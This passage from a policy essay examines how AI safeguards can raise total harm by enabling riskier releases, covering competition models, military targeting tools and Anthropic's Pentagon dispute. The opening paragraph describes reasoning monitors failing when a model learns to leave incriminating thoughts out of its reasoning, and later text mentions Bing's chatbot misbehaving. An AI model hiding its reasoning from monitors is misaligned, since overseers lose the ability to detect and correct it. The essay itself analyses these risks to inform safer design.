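Google gave this episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The mistake did not lead Google to release a model, but the lesson applies to any release that relies on monitors like those OpenAI uses for Astra. These monitors catch less if a model learns to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. A reviewer should ask whether developers have trained the model against the same signal they use to judge it. If they have, an independent check, such as looking at what the model did to the files it worked on,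 is better evidence.

### The climber who is certain to fall

A safeguard might make things worse even if it measured risk perfectly and nobody became less careful because of it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip but not prevent the fall. Without chalk, she will fall soon and break a few bones. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would climb higher before falling and the fall might kill her.

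In the AI version, the climber is AI that keeps getting more powerful, and a fall is a failure that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The argument has four premises.

1. A failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
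4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to the highly implausible conclusion that people should not make AI safer. They challenge readers to say which premise is false. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments from the argument, because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous over time.

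The argument depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose a weak system without safeguards is sure to fail and kill 10,000 people, while a stronger system with safeguards would kill 100,000 if it failed. If the stronger system is also sure to fail, safeguards make expected deaths ten times higher, but if they reduce its chance of ever failing to less than 10%, expected deaths fall.

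Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can become good enough, because fallible people have to write the rules and build the equipment, and each step closer to perfection is harder than the last. They argue that even if safeguards usually improve as fast as the dangers grow, one lapse at the wrong time could be disastrous. This objection is serious over long periods, since a 1% annual risk of failure compounds to 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. But it is a weak objection to a filter on one model that the developer will replace within months.

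The premise about the first failure is more doubtful. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times deadlier, but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that saving the village is right, but answer that AI disasters are less certain, and that an early one might prompt precautions that prevent a later one.

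A fall ends the climber's ascent, but AI development can continue after a failure, so the argument depends on whether small failures lead people to stop or become more careful. Guest and colleagues give an example that partly supports Cappelen and colleagues. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved so openly that it made many people aware of the problem of controlling AI, without doing much harm. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft had not used existing methods to hide the problem. But the warning did not stop developers from releasing far more powerful models since then.

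Misuse filters mostly prevent separate incidents. Stopping one fraud does not usually make the next fraud bigger, so the argument is weak against a fraud filter. It is stronger against a safeguard that hides early signs of a growing problem, as Google's accidental penalty did.

The argument may also not apply to safeguards that reduce the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a good idea, because the climber can grab them as she falls, even though they help her climb higher. But they warn that such measures may change when failures happen. If damage equals the square of the number of years before a failure, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. A measure that makes failure equally likely in year 2 or year 8 keeps the average date the same but raises the average damage to 34 units.

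### Competition between developers

Trammell's model, described earlier, had a single lab. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, look at several companies competing to build a risky technology. Each level of performance has a maximum level of safety that a company can achieve. A safety breakthrough raises that maximum, so a company can build a safer system with the same performance, or give up some of the extra safety to build a more powerful system and beat its rivals.

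For example, suppose the risk of disaster rises in proportion to a system's performance, and two companies each accept a risk of up to 10%, which lets them reach a performance of 100. A breakthrough then halves the risk at every level, so either company could stay at 100 with a risk of 5%. But a company that did so would lose to a rival that went to 120 with a risk of 6%. If each keeps trying to overtake the other until it reaches its old limit, both end up at 200 with a 10% risk, so neither system is safer than before and neither company is ahead.

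A technical limit works like the cap in Trammell's model. If nobody can build a system with performance above 140, the race stops there and the risk is 7%. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already close to the limit. With more cautious companies, a small improvement may not help, and only a large one is sure to.

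Competition can therefore produce an offset of 100%. The model can also produce a larger offset, meaning that the safety improvement backfires, but only under restrictive assumptions about how companies win and how the improvement works at different levels of performance. Modeling Cooperation considers backfiring highly unlikely in practice. The offset exceeds 100% more easily for Trammell's lab, so a reviewer should not treat backfiring as a settled prediction of economic theory.

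Helping the most careful competitor is not a dependable solution either. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model companies that divide their spending between safety and performance. They find that making computing power cheaper for safety-conscious companies does not reliably make the world safer unless those companies are much more safety-conscious than their rivals, because a slightly more careful company may use the money to compete on performance.

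### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues focus on harm that the developer does not bear. When the risk is very high, even a selfish developer withholds its model, because a disaster would ruin the company too. When the risk is very low, release is good for almost everyone. They call the range between the two a "dangerous valley", where release benefits the developer but is too risky for society.

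Suppose a developer gains 10 from releasing a model and would lose 100 in a disaster. Release is in its interest if the chance of disaster is below 10%. Society as a whole, including the developer, gains 50 but would lose 5,000 in a disaster, so release is good for society only if the chance is below 1%. The valley therefore lies between 1% and 10%. The table shows what three safeguards would do.

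| Risk without safeguard | Risk with safeguard | Developer's decision | Expected result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | Changes from no release to release | Falls from 0 to −200 |
| 20% | 0.5% | Changes from no release to release | Rises from 0 to 25 |
| 8% | 2% | Releases in both cases | Rises from −350 to −50 |

The safeguards in the top and bottom rows both cut the risk by three quarters, but the first does great damage and the second does a lot of good. The second does good even though it leaves the model in the valley, because the developer would have released the model anyway. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the developer would do without the safeguard.

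A developer can also enter the valley by mistake. Guest and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer gives advice on using viruses as weapons but still gives advice about other pathogens. If managers don't notice the gap, they may believe the risk is 0.5% when it is 5%.

Anthropic's policy addresses the valley on paper, because it requires the company to consider whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. But the company's own executives make that judgement, and the company earns money if they approve the release. Even if they are sincere, this incentive may lead them to favour release, which is one reason to have outside evaluators. Guest and colleagues are nonetheless confident that work on controlling AI can be very beneficial overall if governments and developers deal with these problems.

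### How a weak rule can lower safety

A safety requirement can also reduce the effort that other people put into safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies. A developer builds a general AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product and the companies share the revenue.

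Suppose each company earns 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and adding *x* units costs *x*². The developer acts first. Each company adds one unit, because safety beyond that costs more than it earns. The product then has 2 units of safety, and each company makes a profit of 4 − 1 = 3.

A regulator now requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 1.6. Although the product already exceeds that level, the rule allows the developer to add nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply all 1.6 units.

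| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Product must reach 1.6 and developer must add 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The developer saves money, and the specialist stays in business because it still makes a small profit. Laufer and colleagues find that some weak rule will backfire like this whenever, without regulation, the developer would put some effort into safety and the specialist would make a profit. Suitable rules for both companies avoid the problem and can make the product safer than it would be with no rules.

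This model concerns regulation rather than filters, and it leaves out the harm to a developer's reputation if its AI becomes less safe. But developers could respond to filters in the same way. If every company that builds an app on an AI model has to install its own filter, the model's developer may spend less on the shared filter. Reviewers should therefore check the whole chain of safeguards, including those that other companies might remove.

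### How much developers are holding back

One reply to these models is that a better filter simply reduces harm when the developer is not holding back, because there is no restraint to relax. Moonshot published the weights of a model that scored 81% on a hacking test, which suggests that fear of misuse was not restraining the company much. Anthropic, however, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). During the pause, better safeguards could bring the next release forward. That is no reason to stop improving them, but a forecast of their benefit should include the effect of an earlier release.

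Another reply is that much safety work reveals danger. If nobody had tested what Mythos could do, Anthropic would have had no good reason to hold it back. Tests can lead to a refusal or an approval, whereas a filter mostly makes approval more likely, so we should not expect the same offset from every kind of safety work. Tests can still do harm if they miss a dangerous ability and give managers false confidence.

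Wider release also has benefits. According to Axios, Anthropic says Fable 5 outscores its competitors' models in areas such as software engineering and scientific research. If harmless requests in the example of the 95% filter grow from 1 million to 30 million a month, there is one extra harmful answer for every 58,000 extra harmless ones. That trade may be worthwhile if the harmful answer is a fraudulent email, but not if it is a workable plan for starting a pandemic.

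Cappelen and colleagues consider it dangerous to appeal to benefits when humanity could end, because nobody can predict the long-term benefits with confidence. The objection is weaker for everyday misuse, where developers can estimate both the benefits and the harms. Developers should also count the harmless requests that the filter blocks. For example, a security researcher outside the selected group might get the weaker model when checking a hospital's network for flaws.

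### Measuring a release that a safeguard caused

No published study appears to have measured how much harm followed a release that would not have happened without a safeguard. Company policies show that safeguards affect decisions, and the models show how this could increase total harm, but neither shows how often that happens.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested part of the theory in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which had pairs of people play rival companies online. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices might lose everything. This risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or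 90% depending on the group.

If risk compensation occurred in the game, players with a maximum risk of 60% should have made more unsafe choices than those with a maximum of 90%, but there was no significant difference. The contrast with the 10% group was larger, but after the first round it was not statistically significant either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so or if they were falling behind.

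The results, from 338 people, are clearer evidence that competition encourages risk than that safety does. Even the evidence about competition is tentative, because the researchers had not planned the analyses of rivals' behaviour in advance. Players also risked only their own winnings, and none could buy or receive a safeguard, so a company deciding whether to expose the public to a risk may behave differently.

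A study of real releases would need evidence of what the developer would have done without the safeguard, and counts of harmful use before and after. It would also need to show how many of the harmful users would otherwise have used a rival's model. There are too few advanced models to compare those just above and just below a danger threshold, as researchers could do with thousands of borrowers on either side of a credit score of 620.

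Individual features provide more cases to study than model releases do. If a developer decides to allow a new kind of request because its filter has improved, the developer could allow those requests for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare harmful use in the two halves over several months. This would work for common harms such as fraud, but catastrophes are too rare for the comparison to detect a change in their likelihood, and too damaging for a developer to wait for one.

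## Deciding whether to supply the tool at all

An AI developer controls both its safeguards and the release of its model. Often, though, one party builds the tool and another decides whether to carry out the harmful plan. An engineer may write software that warns of civilians near a target, which a company then sells to an air force. A utility that plans to cut off customers with unpaid bills may ask an AI assistant to rewrite the plan to spare households with small children. These suppliers can't call off the plan, so they can only help make it less harmful or refuse to help.

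### The case for helping

A harmful plan may go ahead even if nobody supplies the tool. In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-held building. According to the US military's account, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing. Headquarters had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. Software could have compared the coordinates with the list in seconds. Refusing to write that software would not have prevented the attack, because the crew fired without it.

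Larry Lewis, who reviewed civilian casualties in Afghanistan, has long argued for tools of this kind. In work for the research organisation CNA, including the 2022 report *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis proposed AI that would warn a crew when civilians enter the area, or when the crew may be watching a different object from the one it first identified. These tools address misidentification and undetected civilians, which casualty estimates largely miss. They also often operate after someone has approved the strike, so most of the harm they prevent would otherwise have happened. Approvers might still become less careful if they expect a later check to catch their mistakes.

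Palantir sells a tool that works earlier in the process. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, it searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a chosen distance of a proposed target. Every search includes the no-strike list, and the customer can add sources that may be more up to date, such as phone locations or recent photographs from aid groups.

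Another reason to supply a good tool is that doing so can raise the standard of care the law requires of attackers. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and the United States accepts such a duty although it has not ratified the Protocol. The duty falls on the attacker, so a company breaks no rule in Article 57 by declining to sell a tool. But what is feasible depends on what the attacker has, so a commander who has the software and skips its check will find that hard to defend.

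The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts AI tools for military decisions as long as they support human judgement and don't impair or replace it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* warns that such tools can be unreliable and that people may rely on them too much. The ICRC talks to technology companies about designing systems that reduce civilian harm, and urges them to assess how armed forces might use their products.

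### The case for refusing

A tool that spares civilians can also be the reason a strike gets approved. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days in 2015. He blamed a rule that required complete certainty of no collateral damage for some targets. The magazine suggests that AI checks could give commanders the assurance they need to approve strikes faster. Some of the extra strikes may be justified if that assurance is sound, but the supplier would have helped to cause them and could not claim that every strike would have happened anyway.

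Eyal Weizman, an architect who founded the research group Forensic Architecture, develops this objection in *The Least of All Possible Evils* (2011). He argues that people tolerate milder violence more easily and so use it more often, until the total harm exceeds what a harsher method would have caused. The book draws on Hannah Arendt's warning that those who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil.

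One of Weizman's examples is the barrier Israel built in the West Bank. In 2004 Israel's High Court rejected about 30 kilometres of the planned route near the village of Beit Sourik because the harm to Palestinian farmers outweighed the added security. The court also accepted that the army could build a barrier for security reasons. Weizman argues that petitions like this one helped make the barrier acceptable by making it less harmful. But the farmers kept access to land they would otherwise have lost. Weizman's argument shows how moderating a harmful policy can prolong it, but to tell whether that happened here, one would need to know whether Israel would have abandoned the barrier without the petitions. That seems unlikely, since construction was well under way.

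Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, a 2026 article on the law blog Opinio Juris, argues a more recent version of the objection, that human approval gives AI targeting tools a false appearance of legitimacy. These tools find patterns in data and produce profiles of recommended targets. The approving officer sees the recommendation without the context needed to judge questions such as whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting at that moment. The approval may then be a formality, although the public takes it as a sign that somebody exercised care.

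Villar does not call for a ban and accepts tools that only display information and leave people to work out who is a lawful target. On that view, a company could supply a map of nearby hospitals but should hesitate to supply a ranked list of people to attack. The distinction is useful but not sharp, because a map that shows no hospitals near a target can also work as a recommendation to attack. The article also has no data on how often officers look beyond the profile, and some surely do.

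Finally, a supplier may object to taking part even when taking part reduces harm. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams thought it a mistake to treat George's own convictions as just another item in the calculation. That explains why a conscientious engineer might refuse to work on a weapon regardless of how much harm the work would prevent. This position is harder to defend for a civilian warning system, because people the system would have saved will suffer if the engineer refuses.

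### Would the plan go ahead without the tool?

Whether supplying the tool reduces expected harm depends on how likely the plan is to go ahead without it. Suppose a plan does 10 units of harm, the tool halves that to 5, and the plan is certain to go ahead with the tool. Let q be the chance that it would go ahead without the tool. Expected harm is 5 if the supplier provides the tool and 10q if the supplier refuses, so providing it reduces expected harm only if q is above one half.

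| Chance without the tool (q) | Expected harm if refused | Expected harm if supplied | Effect of supplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 5 | 4 less |
| 60% | 6 | 5 | 1 less |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | None |
| 30% | 3 | 5 | 2 more |

More generally, if the tool cuts harm by a share r and the plan goes ahead with it with probability p, supplying it reduces expected harm when

q > p × (1 − r)

This test is the break-even rule applied to a single plan, with p/q in place of the growth in approvals. If p is 1, a tool that removes 90% of the harm passes when q is above 10%, but one that removes 10% passes only when q is above 90%. A supplier of a weak tool therefore has to be nearly sure that the plan would go ahead without it. The test also ignores the plan's benefits, so a tool that fails may still be worth supplying if the plan is good.

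In Kunduz, q was close to 1, but a case from 2010 points the other way. Houston Cantwell, now a retired Air Force general, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from a town. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that bombing the firing positions would have been lawful, but he and his wingman held back because they feared killing civilians nearby. The enemy fire was doing little damage, and 15 minutes later a gunship arrived and destroyed the positions.

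If software had predicted few civilian casualties from a 500-pound bomb, the pilots might have dropped it. The harm from the bomb would then have to be compared with the harm from the gunship attack that happened instead. People who abandon a plan often do something else, which can be more or less harmful, so the expected harm of refusing to supply the tool should include the harm from that alternative.

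Suppliers usually have to guess q. It is probably high if the plan already has approval, money and a start date, and low if the customer has rejected similar plans because of the harm. A customer who says the lawyers won't sign without a lower estimate has more or less admitted that approval depends on the tool. A customer's claim that it will go ahead anyway is weaker evidence, because a customer who wants help has a reason to say this even if it is false.

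An AI assistant has even less information, since it usually cannot investigate. It will also answer many similar requests in much the same way, so its choice works like a policy. Suppose 1,000 organisations ask it to soften plans that each do 10 units of harm, and all 1,000 go ahead once the harm is down to 5. Helping lowers total harm from 7,000 units to 5,000 if 700 of them would have gone ahead anyway, but raises it from 3,000 to 5,000 if only 300 would have. The assistant can also argue against a plan while helping to soften it, which may persuade a few organisations to drop theirs.

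### When another supplier would step in

Refusing to supply a questionable tool can reduce expected harm even if, as suppliers often say, someone else would probably provide it. Let s be the chance that a rival provides an equally good tool after the first supplier refuses. Expected harm after a refusal is then 5s + 10q(1 − s). With q at 30% and no rival, refusing lowers expected harm from 5 to 3. With an 80% chance of a rival, refusing lowers it only to 4.6, which is a fifth of the benefit but still an improvement. When q is high enough that supplying is the better choice, a possible rival reduces the benefit of supplying in the same way.

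The answer can change if the rival's tool is worse. Suppose it cuts harm only from 10 to 8 but still ensures that the plan goes ahead. With q at 30%, expected harm after a refusal is 8s + 3(1 − s), which exceeds 5 when s is above 40%. A careful supplier could then do more good by taking the work, provided its tool is better. Most companies believe their own products are better, so they should seek outside evidence before relying on this argument.

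Suppliers who all reason this way have the same problem as AI developers who justify their releases by citing one another's. The customer is certain to get the tool, even if every supplier would have preferred that nobody built it.

### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2017 Google began supplying AI for Project Maven. It told reporters that the technology flagged images for people to review and was meant to save lives and spare staff tedious work. Several thousand employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

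Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon replaced Google on Maven, with Palantir taking a central role. The Pentagon's AI chief said that by September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems the military had used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to supply AI for classified work. *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story carried by Hiru News, says the deal reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose".

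It is hard to say whether Google was right to leave. The US was carrying out drone strikes before Maven existed, so many later strikes would have gone ahead without it. But Maven may have prompted new ones, and the evidence from Somalia does not show that it reduced civilian harm. Google's withdrawal did not stop the programme, and it gave the Pentagon about nine months to find other suppliers. No one has publicly measured any delay it caused. The clearest effect was on Google, which kept its weapons pledge for more than six years.

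### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was willing to supply the military but refused to remove two limits from its terms. Its Claude model was already in use on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company would not allow its AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets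 without a human. He argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

The Pentagon held that military software must be available for all lawful purposes. There is a serious argument for this. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not a company that does, and a commander needs to know that a system will work in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

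Two courts have disagreed about that response. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no "articulable basis" to believe that the company would sabotage its model. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it.

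#### What replaced Claude

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. The table compares Anthropic's two limits with the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | Model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
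| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Enforcement | Contract | Contract, filters run by OpenAI, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

As written, OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, and that the models run only in the cloud, which it says makes them unsuitable for fully autonomous weapons.

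OpenAI's enforcement may be stronger than Anthropic's. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Lin's opinion, Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits after deployment or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If a supplier cannot check whether a strict rule is followed, that rule may prevent less misuse than a looser one it can check. Outsiders cannot tell which arrangement works better because they cannot inspect either company's classified work.

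OpenAI was one of several replacements. By 1 May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The Pentagon said the first seven had accepted "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. In September a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that Maven had switched "months ago". He told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

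#### What the refusal changed

The refusal did not interrupt supply. Amodei had offered a smooth handover from the start, and in March promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) to keep providing the models at nominal cost for as long as the change took and the government allowed it. When the US campaign against Iran began two days after the refusal, Claude was still helping to suggest and rank targets. Anthropic's limits did not cover that work because people made the final decisions, but Villar considers this kind of human approval inadequate.

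There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used a replacement model for either of the two uses Anthropic did rule out. The refusal may have prevented nothing, or its effects may not have appeared yet.

It may have influenced other suppliers. OpenAI published its own limits the day after reaching its agreement and tightened the wording on surveillance two days later. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. The public argument over Anthropic probably contributed to this, although OpenAI might have sought such limits anyway. But Anthropic says the designation cost it billions in lost business, which gives the next company a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

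These two disputes probably make refusal look less effective than it is, because when a company quietly turns down a project and no one else takes it up, there is no programme to report on. But both disputes suggest that suppliers are easier to replace than they appear. In February 2026 Anthropic supplied the only advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and a rival agreed to take its place within a day of the refusal.

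## Designing a safeguard that counts total harm

A supplier can use the eight steps below to set conditions on providing a tool, and the organisation that uses the tool can follow them to set its own rules. The order matters because people change how they decide once they have a tool, and nobody can reliably reconstruct afterwards what they would have done without it. No organisation appears to have tried all eight steps together, so the evidence supports only individual steps.

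### 1. Record what approvers would decide without the tool

Approvers first read a proposal without the tool's output and write down whether they would accept it. Then they see the output and decide again, and staff keep both answers.

Suppose approvers consider 100 proposals that would each do 10 units of harm. At first they accept 40, which would do 400 units in total. The tool's supplier says it halves harm, which would reduce the total to 200. After seeing the tool's output, approvers accept 38 of those 40, which now do 5 units each, and 22 that they had refused, which now do 8 each. Total harm is 366, a reduction of 34 units instead of 200, so 83% of the promised reduction has been offset. A record of only the final decisions would show 60 approvals, but not which 22 the approvers had first refused.

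In Dane County, likewise, the total number of signature bonds hid the printout's effect on the judge. Before staff build a safeguard for a model, managers can state in writing whether they would release the model without it. Such a statement from Moonshot would help settle whether removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro made safer a release that would have happened anyway, or whether the release depended on removing it.

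Deciding twice takes time, so for frequent decisions a random tenth of cases is enough. The record is easy to falsify, because an approver can say yes to almost everything the first time so that the tool seems to add no approvals. Staff can check for this by comparing the first answers with the approval rate from the year before the tool arrived. A lender could also make a random few of the first answers final, which would give its staff a reason to answer honestly. Nobody should use this method for air strikes.

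### 2. Decide whether the act is permissible before lowering its harm

Some questions have the same answer however much harm a plan does, such as whether the target is military or whether the utility has a legal right to cut off these customers. Someone should answer these before anyone looks for a smaller bomb or a gentler schedule of disconnections. Other questions, such as whether civilian deaths would be excessive, depend on the amount of harm and have to wait until it has been estimated.

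If a meeting begins with a choice between two bombs, the participants have already assumed that there will be a strike. Eyal Weizman raises a similar worry about lesser evils, though his case rests mostly on historical argument. Gregory McNeal found that misidentification caused most harmful incidents in pre-planned US operations. This is a more concrete reason to ask whether to permit a strike before choosing a bomb, because a smaller bomb would still hit the wrong target.

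The question can come up again after approval. Brian Hudson (2026) notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the law of war requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military.

This step takes up specialists' time and can easily become a formality. It works better if the person who decides has not seen the lowered estimate. Staff should also keep refusals on file. A planner who resubmits a refused plan with less expected harm should have to attach the refusal and explain why its reasons no longer apply.

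### 3. Fix the approval threshold before the tool arrives

Leaders should write down the threshold, how staff will measure harm against it, and what happens when the result is unclear. They can change the threshold later if they give a written reason, but the change should apply only to future proposals.

Anthropic's scaling policy contains a public example, although it is a warning level for how much AI speeds up the company's own progress rather than a limit on harm. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects that its models are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause.

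Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but had not seen the confidential evidence in METR's study of Anthropic. Because the threshold was already public, Cotra could compare it with METR's published findings and conclude that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. Anthropic had said that week that it might "imminently" cross it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

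A threshold fixed in advance may be wrong, and the organisation will make some bad decisions before correcting it. People can also get round a threshold by dividing up a plan. If the limit is ten expected deaths, a planner can split one strike expected to kill 12 people into two expected to kill 6 each. Staff should therefore add together the estimates for actions that serve the same purpose. The test described earlier, in which approvers unknowingly reconsider an old refusal, can show whether they have become more lenient while the threshold stayed the same.

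### 4. Limit total harm as well as harm per decision

A limit on each decision does not limit the number of decisions. In Airwars' figures for Somalia, about two thirds of the additional civilian deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes.

The break-even rule also gives the share of harmful requests, b, that an AI filter must stop when a wider release multiplies harmful requests by g. If the earlier version had no filter, the number of harmful answers does not rise as long as

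b ≥ 1 − 1/g

The restricted model in the earlier example answers 1,000 harmful requests a month. If use grows thirtyfold and the share of harmful requests stays the same, the filter must stop 96.7% of them to keep that number from rising. A filter that stops 95% is enough only if use grows no more than twentyfold. If use grows thirtyfold and the public also makes harmful requests three times as often as the selected users did, harmful requests grow ninetyfold and the filter must stop 98.9%.

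How strong the new filter must be also depends on how many harmful answers the restricted model gave. If that model already had a filter that stopped 80% of harmful requests, it gave only 200 harmful answers a month. To stay at 200 after a thirtyfold expansion, the new filter would have to stop 99.3% of harmful requests.

Enforcing the limit requires counting the harmful answers that get through, which are rare. With 30 million answers a month, 1,000 harmful ones are one in 30,000. If reviewers read a random sample of 30,000 answers and find nothing harmful, the monthly total could still plausibly be as high as 3,000. To be fairly confident that the total was below 1,000, they would have to read 90,000 answers and find nothing harmful. An AI model could do most of the reading cheaply, but a model similar to the filter would probably miss the same things.

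Expanding access to the model in stages makes this uncertainty less dangerous. If tests suggest that the filter stops somewhere between 95% and 98% of harmful requests, the developer can let usage grow twentyfold, measure what share of harmful requests gets through, and expand further only if that share is low enough.

Staff can keep the total down on paper by defining harm narrowly or by moving risky customers to a product that the cap does not cover. They may also treat any unused part of the cap as harm they are allowed to cause. Leaders can remove the cap altogether. Israeli commanders reportedly had a daily limit on the number of civilians in Gaza that strikes could endanger, but removed it after two days. The safeguard also needs a separate count of harm to people who gain nothing from the decisions, because the total can fall while their risk rises, as with NASCAR's pit crews.

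#### Adding benefits

A strict cap would block a thirtyfold release with a 95% filter, no matter how useful the model was. To check whether that would be a mistake, suppose each harmless answer is worth 10 cents more than it costs to provide.

| Plan | Harmless answers a month | Their value | Harmful answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release, no filter | 1 million | $0.1 million | 1,000 |
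| 20 times the use, 95% filter | 20 million | $2 million | 1,000 |
| 30 times the use, 95% filter | 30 million | $3 million | 1,500 |
| 30 times the use, 96.7% filter that also blocks 1% of harmless requests | 29.7 million | $2.97 million | 1,000 |

Compared with the restricted release, the thirtyfold release with a 95% filter adds $2.9 million in value and 500 harmful answers. The twentyfold release provides most of that value without any extra harm. Going from twentyfold to thirtyfold adds only $1 million, so the 500 extra harmful answers are worth accepting only if they do less than $2,000 of damage each on average. Comparing the thirtyfold release only with the restricted release would set that limit too high, at $5,800.

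The stricter filter prevents those 500 answers at a cost of $30,000 in lost value, or $60 per answer. If the developer can build it at little cost, it is the better choice whenever a harmful answer does more than $60 of damage.

Exceeding the cap could therefore require someone senior to approve a written comparison of this kind, which includes the best plan that stays under the cap. A developer that profits from the release will tend to overestimate the benefits, so someone outside the product team should set the values in the comparison. Leaders should also decide beforehand how much weight to give victims who get none of the benefits. If their losses count double, the break-even damage in the twentyfold comparison drops from $2,000 to $1,000. For a harm such as a pandemic, where nobody can estimate the damage with any confidence, the cap should have no exceptions.

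### 5. Show the range of the estimate and what it leaves out

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company expressed less certainty in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2. It thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

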